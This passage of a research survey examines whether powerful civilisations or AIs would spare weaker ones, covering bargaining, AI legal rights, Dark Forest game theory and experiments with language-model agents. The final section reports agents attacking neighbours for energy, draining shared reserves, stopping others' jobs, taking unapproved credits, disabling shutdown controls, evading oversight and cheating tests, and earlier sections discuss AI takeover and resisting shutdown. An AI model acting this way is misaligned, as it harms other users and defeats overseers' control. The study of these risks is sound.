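A stronger civilisation might spare a weaker one in exchange for something from a third party. Christiano suggests that humans who had kept control of their AIs would give up more than a billionth of a universe so that humans would survive in cases where they had lost control. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens. Either deal requires a buyer who has something the AI wants and can tell whether the AI has kept its side. A buyer who only wanted the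 scans would give the AI no reason to leave anyone alive on Earth.

### Power without conquest

States seek power but don't destroy every rival. Rory Svarc uses this comparison to argue that an AI could want power without wanting it enough to exterminate anyone. A state may also give at least some weight to the welfare of people in other countries. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose work Svarc was criticising, are sympathetic to the point but reply that states also keep the peace by deterring one another, which requires roughly comparable power. Humanity might be unable to deter a vastly stronger AI, in which case human survival would depend on how much the AI valued human welfare.

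A weak civilisation might also survive because one strong neighbour protects it from another. Cappelen and colleagues consider a world with many superintelligent AIs, each with an even chance of sharing human values. If the AIs bargain rather than fight, the friendly ones will end up with about half of all resources, and humanity will survive. If there were only one AI, with the same odds, humanity would have an even chance of losing everything.

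They list several ways this protection could fail. The AIs might fight, or the unfriendly ones might find it easy to kill people anyway. Sharing human values might also make an AI less capable, and so weaker in bargaining. The protection works only if no unfriendly AI has a decisive advantage over the friendly ones.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, sets concern for people aside and asks when an AI would expect to gain by attacking. The answer depends on how much it values cooperation, successful aggression and failed aggression. If these are worth C, S and F to it, and p is its chance of success, it gains by attacking when

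pS + (1 − p)F > C

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one is worth 0. An AI that gets 60 from cooperating will attack if its chance of success is above 60%, but one that gets 95 will attack only if the chance is above 95%. Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force.

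An AI with a decisive advantage is practically certain to win (p ≈ 1), so it will attack unless cooperation gives it about as much as conquest would. People could offer that much to an AI whose goal can be satisfied, but an AI with a limitless goal would have to receive nearly everything. Yudkowsky doubts that developers would settle for easily satisfied machines. He writes that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

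### Legal rights for machines

An AI is more likely to attack if peace offers it nothing. Cappelen and colleagues point out that people may constantly destroy AIs, replace them with better models and take everything they produce. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that current law creates this situation, because an AI is its owner's property. If it has goals of its own, the owner will want to shut it down or reprogram it, and the AI will want to prevent that.

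They describe the result as a game between humans and AIs. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Legal position of AIs | Neither attacks | Only one attacks | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property of their owners | 3,000 each | Attacker gets 5,000, the other gets 0 | 1,000 each |
| Able to make enforceable contracts | 3 each for every trade | Attacker gets 5,000, the other gets 0 | 1,000 each |

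As long as AIs are property, humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't help much, because they already expect to be shut down. A treaty wouldn't help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

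Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal. After 1,667 such trades, each side would have gained more than the payoff of 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack. Attacking would still be the best reply to an attack, so each side would have to trust the other to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein think granting these rights would help signal peaceful intentions.

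There is evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But an AI might be able to replace its trading partners with copies of itself, which none of these people could do.

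The argument also depends on the AI's patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade is worth only a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that traded once a day would have to value a payoff a year from now at more than about 80% of the same payoff today. A less patient AI would do better by attacking, even if trade could continue forever.

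A more serious problem is that the prize for winning a war is assumed to stay at 5,000 while the gains from trade keep growing. An AI that won could put what it seized to work, so its gains from winning would grow too. The comparison depends on whether people produce more of what the AI wants than it could produce with their land, energy and matter. Horses lost their jobs because people could produce more by using the same resources in other ways.

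Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of moderate power, which would run a real risk by going to war. They accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to keep the peace, because it could win with almost no losses and would need nothing from people. With less powerful AIs, they expect trade to remain worthwhile for a long time. The better an AI is at its most important work, the more it loses by spending time on lesser tasks, so the more it gains by leaving those tasks to humans.

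Trade would still fail if the AI were mainly short of something people need to live, such as energy. Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might end such a shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors. This seems too hopeful for an expander with an insatiable goal, which could use all the light of its star and still seek more.

They also mention a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources the AIs wanted if the AIs took over. Even an AI that was certain to win would then gain less from conquest, unless it could disable the system first.

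### Norms among the powerful

A civilisation with a decisive advantage over its neighbour may be weak compared with others. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, uses "cosmic host" for whoever's preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of galaxy-sized civilisations, superintelligent machines, gods, or the builders of a simulation we live in. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because there are several ways one could exist. If the universe is infinite, for example, it should contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, though nearly all would be out of our reach.

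A host might be able to influence places it can't reach. Suppose a newcomer cares about something in the host's region. The host could predict how the newcomer will behave in its own region, and treat that thing well or badly depending on the prediction. A newcomer that understood this would have a reason to behave as the host wished. The possibility of meeting members of the host later might give it another reason.

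Bostrom suggests that the host may have norms, either because advanced societies come to want similar things or because they find ways to coordinate. He argues that newcomers would have prudential and moral reasons to respect these norms. In one of his analogies, a traveller shares a sleeping compartment with several people who have all asked to keep the window open. The traveller may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if the others could not stop him from closing it.

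Bostrom's advice is meant for humanity as it builds superintelligent machines, but it could also apply to a strong civilisation deciding what to do about a weak one. Sparing a planet like Earth would use so few of the strong civilisation's resources that even a remote chance of a penalty might be reason enough to do it. Suppose the civilisation would lose a thousandth of its resources if it were penalised for breaking the host's norms, and 4.5 parts in ten billion if it spared the planet. It should then spare the planet if it thinks the chance of a penalty for not doing so is above about one in two million.

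This argument assumes that the host would object to the planet's destruction, that it could predict or find out about it, and that it could affect something the stronger civilisation cared about. Bostrom doesn't claim to know what the host's norms would be. He lists several ways a host might weigh its members' wishes, including one vote for each civilisation, one vote for each unit of energy, and more votes for the powerful. A host that favoured the powerful might not object if a strong civilisation took a weak one's planet.

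## Would fear make civilisations strike first?

A civilisation that has no use for its neighbour's planet might still destroy the neighbour out of fear of what it could become. The best-known version is the Dark Forest argument, from a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. Greg Bear had used a similar idea in a 1987 novel, but Liu presented his as a chain of reasoning. Philosophers and computer scientists have since examined whether that reasoning holds.

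### The Dark Forest

In the novel, an astrophysicist gives another character two axioms for a science of civilisations. As Fiction Unbound's *The Dark Forest* quotes them, the first is that survival is a civilisation's primary need, and the second is that civilisations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays constant. The astrophysicist adds two ideas, "chains of suspicion" and "the technological explosion".

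The chain of suspicion begins because neither of two civilisations can tell whether the other is benevolent. Each also knows that the other doubts it, which gives it more reason to worry. The technological explosion means a weak civilisation might become powerful very quickly. Discover's *China's Dark Forest Answer to Star Wars Optimism* compares such a neighbour to a ticking time bomb. Liu's characters conclude that a civilisation, like a hunter in a dark forest full of other armed hunters, should keep silent and destroy any other it finds.

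Only the second axiom is about resources. The first is close to the claim that nearly any agent has reason to keep existing, and the two added ideas are about fear. *Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) finds that the axioms alone imply at most some pressure towards conflict. To derive the conclusion that civilisations stay silent and attack others, Ou adds five conditions about information, communication and the growth of technology, and shows that dropping any one of them allows a case in which part of the conclusion fails.

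We can see what each premise contributes by removing it. If civilisations stopped growing, they could still fear each other. If they could verify each other's intentions, they would still compete for matter, but they could bargain over it. If technology never advanced in sudden leaps, a strong civilisation could watch a weak neighbour and leave it alone until it became dangerous. The possibility of a leap has much the same effect as the rising rival in Powell's model, even if the strong civilisation doesn't expect to be overtaken and merely can't rule it out.

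The case for attacking on sight therefore comes mainly from the premises about suspicion and sudden leaps, though resource-seeking makes the fear more reasonable.

### The first-strike trap

Koberlein (2023), in *Place Your Bets*, explains the trap with two strangers who meet while lost in the woods. They would do best to look for a way out together, but either might knock the other unconscious and steal his things, so each may decide to hit first to be safe.

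The table gives illustrative payoffs for two civilisations in this position, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A strikes | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

A does better to wait if it is sure that B will wait (10 rather than 8), and to strike if it is sure that B will strike (4 rather than 0). Peace and war are therefore both stable once each side expects them. Trust alone would be enough to keep the peace here, unlike in Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AIs without legal rights, where attacking was the better choice whatever the other side did.

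Let p be the probability A assigns to B striking. Waiting is worth 10(1 − p) to A, and striking is worth 8(1 − p) + 4p. Striking is better whenever p is above one third, so A can have reason to strike even if it thinks B probably won't.

Game theorists call an outcome of such a game risk-dominant if each side's action in it is the better choice when the other side is equally likely to wait or strike. When p is one half, waiting is worth 5 and striking is worth 6, so war is risk-dominant even though both sides prefer peace.

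Fear can also spread from a small number of hostile civilisations to everyone else. Suppose that 10% of civilisations would strike whatever they believed, and another 30% are so nervous that they strike if they see more than a 5% chance of being attacked. The other 60% have the payoffs in the table, so they strike if the chance is above one third. The hostile 10% cause the nervous 30% to strike, which raises the chance of attack to 40%, so the rest strike as well. If only 20% were nervous, the chance would stop at 30% and the remaining 70% would wait. A small difference in the number of nervous civilisations can therefore determine whether most civilisations wait or all of them strike.

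Steven Firth, whose 2023 paper Koberlein describes, replies that the trap arises only because both sides prefer safety to reward. He argues that we would already know a lot about aliens who contacted us, because they evolved in the same physical universe and must have cooperated to develop their technology. Both sides would also have a lot to gain from exchanging knowledge.

Even a civilisation that maximised its average payoff in the table would strike when p was above one third, so the trap doesn't depend on unusual caution. Firth's point about the gains from contact does matter, though. If mutual peace were worth 20 instead of 10, striking would be better only when p was above three quarters, and peace would be risk-dominant. His point about cooperation is weaker, because members of a species can cooperate very well with each other and still attack outsiders.

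### Would talking help?

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that contact with aliens would be especially likely to lead to this trap. They draw on a leading view in the philosophy of language, that an utterance gets its meaning from how speakers use it in a context. People can learn a completely unknown language, but only by interacting with its speakers and seeing what they do when they speak. Radio messages between stars come without a shared context, and each reply may take centuries. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that the two sides couldn't communicate meaningfully by exchanging signals, and that fear might then push them towards mutual destruction. They think even knowing where an alien civilisation is would be dangerous, because anyone who knew could easily make contact.

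Their game theory is informal. Dam (2026) notes in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that they start with a two-player game about the Cold War, in which war is risk-dominant, and apply it to first contact by analogy. They write that attacking first is humanity's risk-dominant strategy, but add that concluding that we ought to do so "might be premature".

The Cold War is a reason for that caution, because the two superpowers never attacked each other directly. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis could answer that Americans and Russians were able to talk. But translation would solve only part of the problem, because a civilisation about to strike would also send peaceful messages. Like the announcements in Fearon's model, such a message wouldn't show that the sender was peaceful.

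### Simulated civilisations

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated pairs of civilisations to find out when rational ones would attack. Each civilisation has a technology level that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The higher the level, the further the civilisation can see and strike, until at about 96% of the maximum it can reach the whole simulated universe. At each step, one randomly chosen civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing. Hiding makes its technology look less advanced. If the target is weaker and within reach, an attack instantly sends it back to the beginning of its development.

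The model contains no resources. A civilisation loses 1 point if another destroys it, and it gains only safety by attacking, except in some runs where attacking itself earned a small reward. Kuusela and Roy call a civilisation "selfish" if it loses no points by attacking, and "weakly universalist" if its moral reluctance means it loses 0.1 points. Leaving aside delays, a weakly universalist civilisation would accept a risk of destruction of up to 10% rather than attack.

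Attacks were rare whenever they carried a noticeable penalty. They made up about a quarter of all actions when there was no penalty, and about half when they earned a reward. The stronger civilisation in those runs attacked on every one of its turns.

Kuusela and Roy then modelled a strong civilisation with a weaker neighbour that might overtake it. In some runs, the strong civilisation assumed its neighbour acted at random. In others, it treated the neighbour as a rational agent, and either knew the neighbour's values or thought the neighbour was equally likely to be selfish or weakly universalist. The table shows how often the strong civilisation attacked.

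| | Neighbour assumed to act at random | Rational neighbour, values known | Rational neighbour, values unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking is free | Always | Always | Not tested |
| Attacking costs 0.1 | More often the surer it is of being overtaken | Never | Up to about 23% of the time |

When both civilisations were weakly universalist and knew it, the stronger one realised that it would no longer be a threat once its neighbour overtook it, so the neighbour would have no reason to attack. When the stronger one was unsure of its neighbour's values, it sometimes struck first, though reluctantly. The weaker one also hid in 30–50% of cases, whereas before it had almost never done so.

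The 23% figure is very rough, with a margin of error of nearly 25 percentage points. The contrast with the runs in which the strong civilisation never attacked is more informative. It is stronger evidence that uncertainty about values causes attacks than it is for the claim in the paper's title. Thinking about the neighbour's reasoning removed the attacks when values were known, and Kuusela and Roy didn't test a simpler reasoner that was unsure about values.

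Kuusela and Roy's finding that selfish civilisations always create a warlike universe depends on attackers risking little in the model. An attacker knows where its neighbour is, its weapon arrives at once, and a successful strike leaves nobody able to retaliate. Even a small risk of retaliation would give a selfish civilisation a reason to hesitate. They acknowledge that real civilisations might not know of each other's existence, or might be able to exchange simple messages such as "I am not a threat".

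### What an attacker risks

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, argues that rational civilisations would avoid unprovoked attacks because they could never be sure of escaping retaliation. He draws on the Cold War. In 1954, a study group of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had built a large stock of hydrogen bombs, which is the same reasoning as in the Dark Forest. The United States did not carry out the plan, and Korhonen gives fear of retaliation as a major reason, alongside moral and political objections.

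An interstellar attacker would have to rely on old information. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart on average. The attacker would see its target as it was 200 years earlier, and its weapons would take at least another 200 years to arrive. With 100,000 civilisations, the total delay would be nearly 900 years. In that time the target might have settled other star systems or overtaken the attacker. In Liu's novel, one reason to strike first is that the target might suddenly leap ahead in technology, but such a leap could also make the strike fail.

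Survivors would also be a danger to the attacker. Even a few thousand people in a distant space habitat could rebuild a civilisation, and they would know that somebody had tried to kill them. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 survivors growing by 1% a year would number seven billion in little more than 700 years. It would take about 1,400 years at that rate, or about 700 at 2%, but either period is short for a civilisation that wanted lasting safety.

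Other civilisations might also notice the attack and destroy the attacker before it reached them. These could include the victim's colonies or even the attacker's own, which might fear its aggression. A target that looked weak could be bait set by a stronger civilisation to expose hostile neighbours.

Korhonen combines these risks in one formula:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no others)

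The attacker avoids punishment only if four conditions hold. It must have correctly identified everything it needs to destroy, its weapons must hit those targets hard enough, the attack must permanently end the victim's ability to retaliate, and no other civilisation must be able and willing to step in. If the attacker is 95% sure of each condition, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. At 90% it is 34%. To reduce the risk to 1%, the attacker would have to be about 99.75% sure of each.

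Korhonen thinks a risk near 20% would make most attackers hesitate, if a single probe that got through could ruin their planet. He compares this with a study that considered the ability to destroy any ten cities enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the country's population.

Korhonen's 19% estimate could be too high. The formula multiplies the four probabilities as if they were independent, but good intelligence would raise several of them together. If the four conditions always held or failed together, the risk would be 5%. The formula also assumes that every failure brings retaliation, though Korhonen says that survivors might be unable or unwilling to strike back.

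Waiting is also risky. A civilisation that thought its neighbour had a 30% chance of destroying it might strike first despite a 19% chance of punishment. Korhonen's argument therefore works best against attacking a neighbour merely because it could become a threat one day, which is the case he set out to examine.

He also expects the most fearful civilisations to be those confined to one star system, since a single attack could destroy them. An expander spread over a thousand systems would have less to fear from any one neighbour, though its expansion could make others more afraid of it. Korhonen adds that a civilisation nobody could harm would have little reason to attack, but this assumes it doesn't want its neighbours' matter. An expander with an insatiable goal might attack them just to take that matter.

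### Hiding instead of striking

Yu (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, agrees with Liu that civilisations should hide, but not that they should attack. He recommends hiding as protection against unknown risks. In passages that Dam quotes, he argues against attacking because a civilisation can't be certain that more advanced ones won't see it do so. In the forest analogy, a hunter who shoots a child may attract better hunters looking for whoever fired.

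A civilisation might then want its neighbour destroyed but prefer that another civilisation attack. Dam reports a game by Noemi Navarro and Jean-Christophe Pereau in which many civilisations have discovered the same planet and each would like another to destroy it. As their number grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − c/v, where c is what a civilisation loses by launching an attack and v is what it gains from the planet's destruction. If c is a fifth of v, the chance stays near 80% even when many civilisations are each hoping that another will attack.

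The physicist Adrian Kent suggests in *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) that if conspicuous species tend to attract attackers, the survivors will mostly be inconspicuous. Some might be hiding on purpose, but others might never have decided to hide and might live longer just because they lack the curiosity to explore or send messages.

Kent acknowledges that his idea has a problem, because an attack would expose the attacker. Anyone watching a conspicuous species disappear would suspect that another species had arrived. The attacker could make the victim seem to have destroyed itself, but observers would stop believing this if it happened too often in one region. If the fear of exposure deterred every attacker, conspicuous species would be safe. So Kent claims only that selection has made conspicuous species much rarer, and he admits that this isn't clearly the most likely outcome even if life is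 common.

He also gives a reason to attack even a harmless neighbour. A noisy neighbour may draw powerful predators to the area, so a species that only wants to hide might destroy it. This is risky, since the attack might be easier to notice than the noise.

Hiding fits badly with Liu's second axiom. A civilisation that keeps growing uses more energy and gives off more waste heat, which makes it easier to find. To stay hidden, it would have to limit its growth, or at least its energy use. Fear strong enough to explain the quiet sky would therefore also hold back resource-seeking, at least in civilisations that couldn't defend themselves against whoever might find them.

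Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the idea of a crowded galaxy. They argue that if we found one alien civilisation nearby, we should infer that there are many more we haven't observed. Since we still exist despite having so many neighbours, something may be preventing civilisations from attacking one another. If we and the newly found aliens both reasoned this way, neither side would expect an attack or strike first out of fear.

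The inference from one neighbour to many is reasonable, since it would be a strange coincidence if the only two civilisations in the galaxy lived side by side. The inference that they are restrained is weaker. We may have survived only because nobody has noticed us, in which case being found would remove our protection. We would also be reasoning only from surviving civilisations, because we couldn't see those that had already been destroyed. Still, in the two-by-two game, any evidence that brings a civilisation's estimate of the chance of attack below one third makes waiting the better choice, even if it doesn't prove restraint.

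### Players nobody has seen

Most of the formal arguments leave out civilisations that neither side has noticed. Dam, a computer scientist, examined sixteen treatments of the decision whether to strike first, nine about civilisations and seven from the theory of human conflict. Ten, including those by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, Kuusela and Roy, and Powell, assume that everyone involved is known. The other six include unseen agents only through simulations, informal arguments, or games in which those agents reply instantly. Dam didn't select the sixteen at random, so the count shows little about the literature as a whole.

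Dam's own model describes a civilisation that has located one other and wants to survive for as long as possible. It can strike the other civilisation, collaborate with it or do neither. Agents it hasn't seen may attack it, help it or strike the other civilisation, and what they do may depend on what it chooses.

Suppose it knows that the other civilisation will attack at every later step. It has a 90% chance of getting through any step in which nobody attacks it. The enemy's attacks succeed 99% of the time and its own strikes succeed 90% of the time. Nobody attacks it in the first step. Over three steps, the present one and two later ones, the number of steps it can expect to be there for is

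striking: 1 + 0.9 + 0.73 = 2.63

doing neither: 1 + 0.9 + 0.01 = 1.91

Striking looks clearly better. But an unseen agent might punish a civilisation that strikes and protect one that doesn't. Dam therefore asks how probable it can be that any unseen agent acts before some belief about what such agents would do reverses the answer. That threshold is

m / (m + a(n − 1))

where m is the advantage of the favoured course if no unseen agent acts, a is the chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks, and n is the number of later steps. In the example, m is 0.722 and a(n − 1) is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.445. If the civilisation thinks the chance of an unseen agent acting is no higher than that, striking is better on average, whatever else it believes. Above the threshold, some beliefs favour striking and others don't.

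If the civilisation assumes nothing about the unseen agents, the threshold for striking is always below one half, because the most those agents could do to reverse the answer, a(n − 1), always exceeds m. The threshold falls towards zero over longer periods.

| Later steps | Threshold for striking, nothing assumed | Threshold if no unseen agent would help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
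| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The steep fall in the middle column comes from the possibility of a very powerful helper. Without help, a civilisation with a 10% risk of perishing at every step would last about ten steps on average, even if it had no enemies. A helper could keep it alive for nearly all two hundred steps, which is far more than it could gain by striking. If we rule out helpers, the threshold hardly changes with time.

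Distance makes the answer more secure. Over six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if an unseen agent's reply cannot arrive before the fifth step. But a civilisation can never be certain that no unseen agent is closer.

Dam's result is compatible with a civilisation having good reasons to strike even above the threshold. The belief that would make striking the wrong choice may be a strange one, in which some hidden power is almost certain to reward patience and punish violence. Someone who finds that absurd can still favour a strike, but has to defend an opinion about agents that nobody has observed, and studying the known enemy won't show whether that opinion is right.

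The same applies to arguments against striking. Korhonen and Yu both assume that exposure makes an attacker less safe, but Dam constructs a case in which it helps. A strong predator can attack only once and is about to attack our civilisation. If our civilisation strikes its neighbour, it reveals itself to a weak predator, whose attack will arrive first and has a 10% chance of success. The strong predator now sees a greater risk that its target will already be gone, so it attacks someone else. Over seven steps, our civilisation survives for an expected 4.87 steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing. The case is contrived, but it shows that nobody can prove from general principles that attracting attention is always worse.

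Dam makes one exception, for an agent that knows all but one of its options would destroy it. Such an agent should take the remaining option, whoever else may be out there. Otherwise, the results favour neither striking nor holding back.

They are especially awkward for the Dark Forest, because Liu's argument explains the silence only if there are many hidden hunters. With that many, a civilisation could hardly dismiss the chance that one of them would act, so its case for firing would have to consider their responses as well as the target.

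## What do present AI agents do when resources are scarce or shared?

Nobody has observed two civilisations meeting, but researchers can put AI agents in a small simulated world, make something scarce and record what happens. Most of these agents run on language models. A program describes a situation to the model in text, the model replies with an action, and the program carries it out and describes the result. These agents are far weaker than the ones in the theoretical arguments, but the experiments can show whether resource-seeking and aggression appear when nobody has asked for them.

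### Hostility written into the rules

In an early experiment, *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played civilisations that could cooperate, hide or launch a war of annihilation. An attacker needed at least twice its target's military strength to win, and the winner gained half of the target's other resources. Each civilisation was pacifist, militarist or isolationist. The instructions for militarists described a "dark forest universe" and included the line "we must strike first, or we will be eliminated", so the experiment couldn't show whether the models would turn hostile without such instructions.

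Xue and colleagues write that they programmed militarists to attack weaker neighbours "with absolute certainty", and the militarists did so. The researchers nevertheless present this result as support for Stephen Hawking's warning against revealing ourselves to aliens. They also gave the civilisations names such as Borg, Klingons and Three-Body, so the models could have drawn on science fiction as well as their instructions.

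The simulation is a little more informative about the effects of delayed news. When news arrived instantly, militarists declared war immediately. When it took several rounds, they still attacked weaker civilisations but built up their forces before attacking equal or stronger ones. Even this build-up follows partly from the rule that they needed twice the target's strength. In Kuusela and Roy's simulations, by contrast, civilisations had to work out whether attacking was worthwhile.

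### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that gather food. They gave the agents no instruction to survive or compete. Moving uses two units of energy and staying still uses one. Food provides 50 units, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also reproduce, share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

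When food was plentiful, agents shared it and reproduced. Once GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, they mostly stayed where they were, as if they had a goal that could be satisfied, whereas GPT-4o agents in the same world kept exploring.

In the harshest test, two neighbouring agents had 20 units each and there was no food. In a separate test, Masumori and Ikegami told an agent to fetch treasure and warned it that the only route crossed deadly poison.

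| Model | Attacked neighbour | Attacked, when told it was playing a game | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
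| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

One agent announced, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Agents made attacks like this without being told to, which somewhat supports the view that scarcity alone can lead to aggression. But five of the eight models never attacked. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so each model may have had as few as six trials.

The results also don't seem to reflect a single survival drive. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half of the trials but always walked into the poison when ordered to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away but usually refused to cross the poison. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models absorbed habits of survival from human writing. If so, the aggression came from training data, and the models may have attacked without reasoning that energy would help them achieve a goal.

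The instructions may have encouraged this too, since they mentioned death and listed killing as a way to get energy. A model trained on many survival stories could easily continue this one in the usual way. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attacks from 83% to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that its aggression reflected a real survival instinct, but it could equally mean that the model was playing whatever role the description suggested.

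Agents may be less ruthless when they have to decide together. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery that can't feed them all in the harshest setting. They can write laws, including ones that expel a member, as short computer programs and vote on them. The agents readily drafted expulsion laws that would have saved the group, but almost never passed them. Their willingness to sacrifice one another could also be steered, which is evidence against a fixed drive.

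### Using up a shared reserve

Agents can also harm one another without attacking, by taking too much from a common supply. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had four copies of a model act as electricity users who produce spare power by day and need more at night. They could all draw on a shared reserve, which refilled each round by

rS(1 − S/K)

where S is the energy stored, K is the reserve's capacity and r is its rate of renewal. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full, at rK/4 per round. In the scarcest setting, K was 60 kilowatt-hours and r was 0.611, so it could refill by at most about 9.2 kilowatt-hours a round, while the four agents needed 11. They could still preserve it by using slightly less power or contributing some of their daytime surplus.

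Each agent was told to keep its own power supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce the shared reserve's future capacity. The agents weren't asked to cooperate and couldn't communicate. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet demand. In the scarcest setting, they ran it down to an average of 39–58% below its most productive level over 24 rounds.

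The models behaved like selfish agents who cared too little about the future to preserve the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish agents would preserve it for their own later use if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, they would run it down by about as much as the worst of the models did. Omohundro's chess robot, which wants resources because it can use them for a long time, would have had good reason to protect the reserve.

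### Interfering with others, or doing nothing

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each work for a different person. It tested five models in 77 scenarios across four settings: a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. In the first setting, between four and sixteen agents shared a budget too small for all their jobs, and any agent could stop another's job.

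GPT-5.6 and Qwen 3.8 agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. All the agents faced the same scarcity, so the difference must come mainly from how their developers built and trained them. However, Paliskara and colleagues used Sonnet 5 itself to judge whether the other agent had consented, and didn't check its judgements against human ones.

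Groups usually completed more valuable work in runs with interference than in runs of the same scenario without it. Inaction was often a bigger problem than interference. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent acting for everyone.

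Copies of one model can also waste resources by all making the same choice. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical information chose between two sites, A and B, after learning that A had started working. When all nine went to A, they left B idle and completed fewer jobs than they would have on average if each had chosen at random with suitable odds.

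The same tendency can cause a rush on a shared system. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they sent it automatic requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. The agents were only trying to get their jobs through, so modest goals were enough to cause a destructive rush.

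### Taking what the task doesn't allow

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests more directly whether agents will break a rule to get resources. Ten models were given seven ordinary office tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut that breaks a rule. In one task, an agent has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It can ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts include using an account with greater privileges and disabling shutdown controls.

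The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, taking a shortcut in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Telling the agents that success was critical made little difference, but blocking the approved method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. This pattern fits the weaker form of the instrumental argument, in which agents take resources when they can't reach their goal without them. It gives little support to the idea that agents seek more resources whatever their task.

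*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models maintain a Linux computer and counted any attempt to gather resources, escape oversight or resist termination beyond what the work required. Over 2,800 tasks, corrected estimates of how often models did this ranged from zero to about 5%, depending on the model. The method detected every case in a test where models were explicitly told to seek power, but that doesn't show it would catch a model that was hiding what it did.

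Azarm and colleagues found that cheating on the tests and resisting changes to goals were more pronounced than power-seeking. This happens to match Gallow's finding that an agent with random desires is biased towards keeping those desires but has no general bias towards resources. The desires of trained models, however, are hardly random.

Even a low rate of rule-breaking can matter when agents are widely used. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of breaking the rules on each task, it would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of breaking them at least once in a hundred tasks.

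Both benchmarks are biased towards reassuring results because most of their tasks can be finished. An agent that has fixed a server or submitted a job has little use for more computing power. The theory makes its strongest predictions about insatiable goals, which these benchmarks hardly test.

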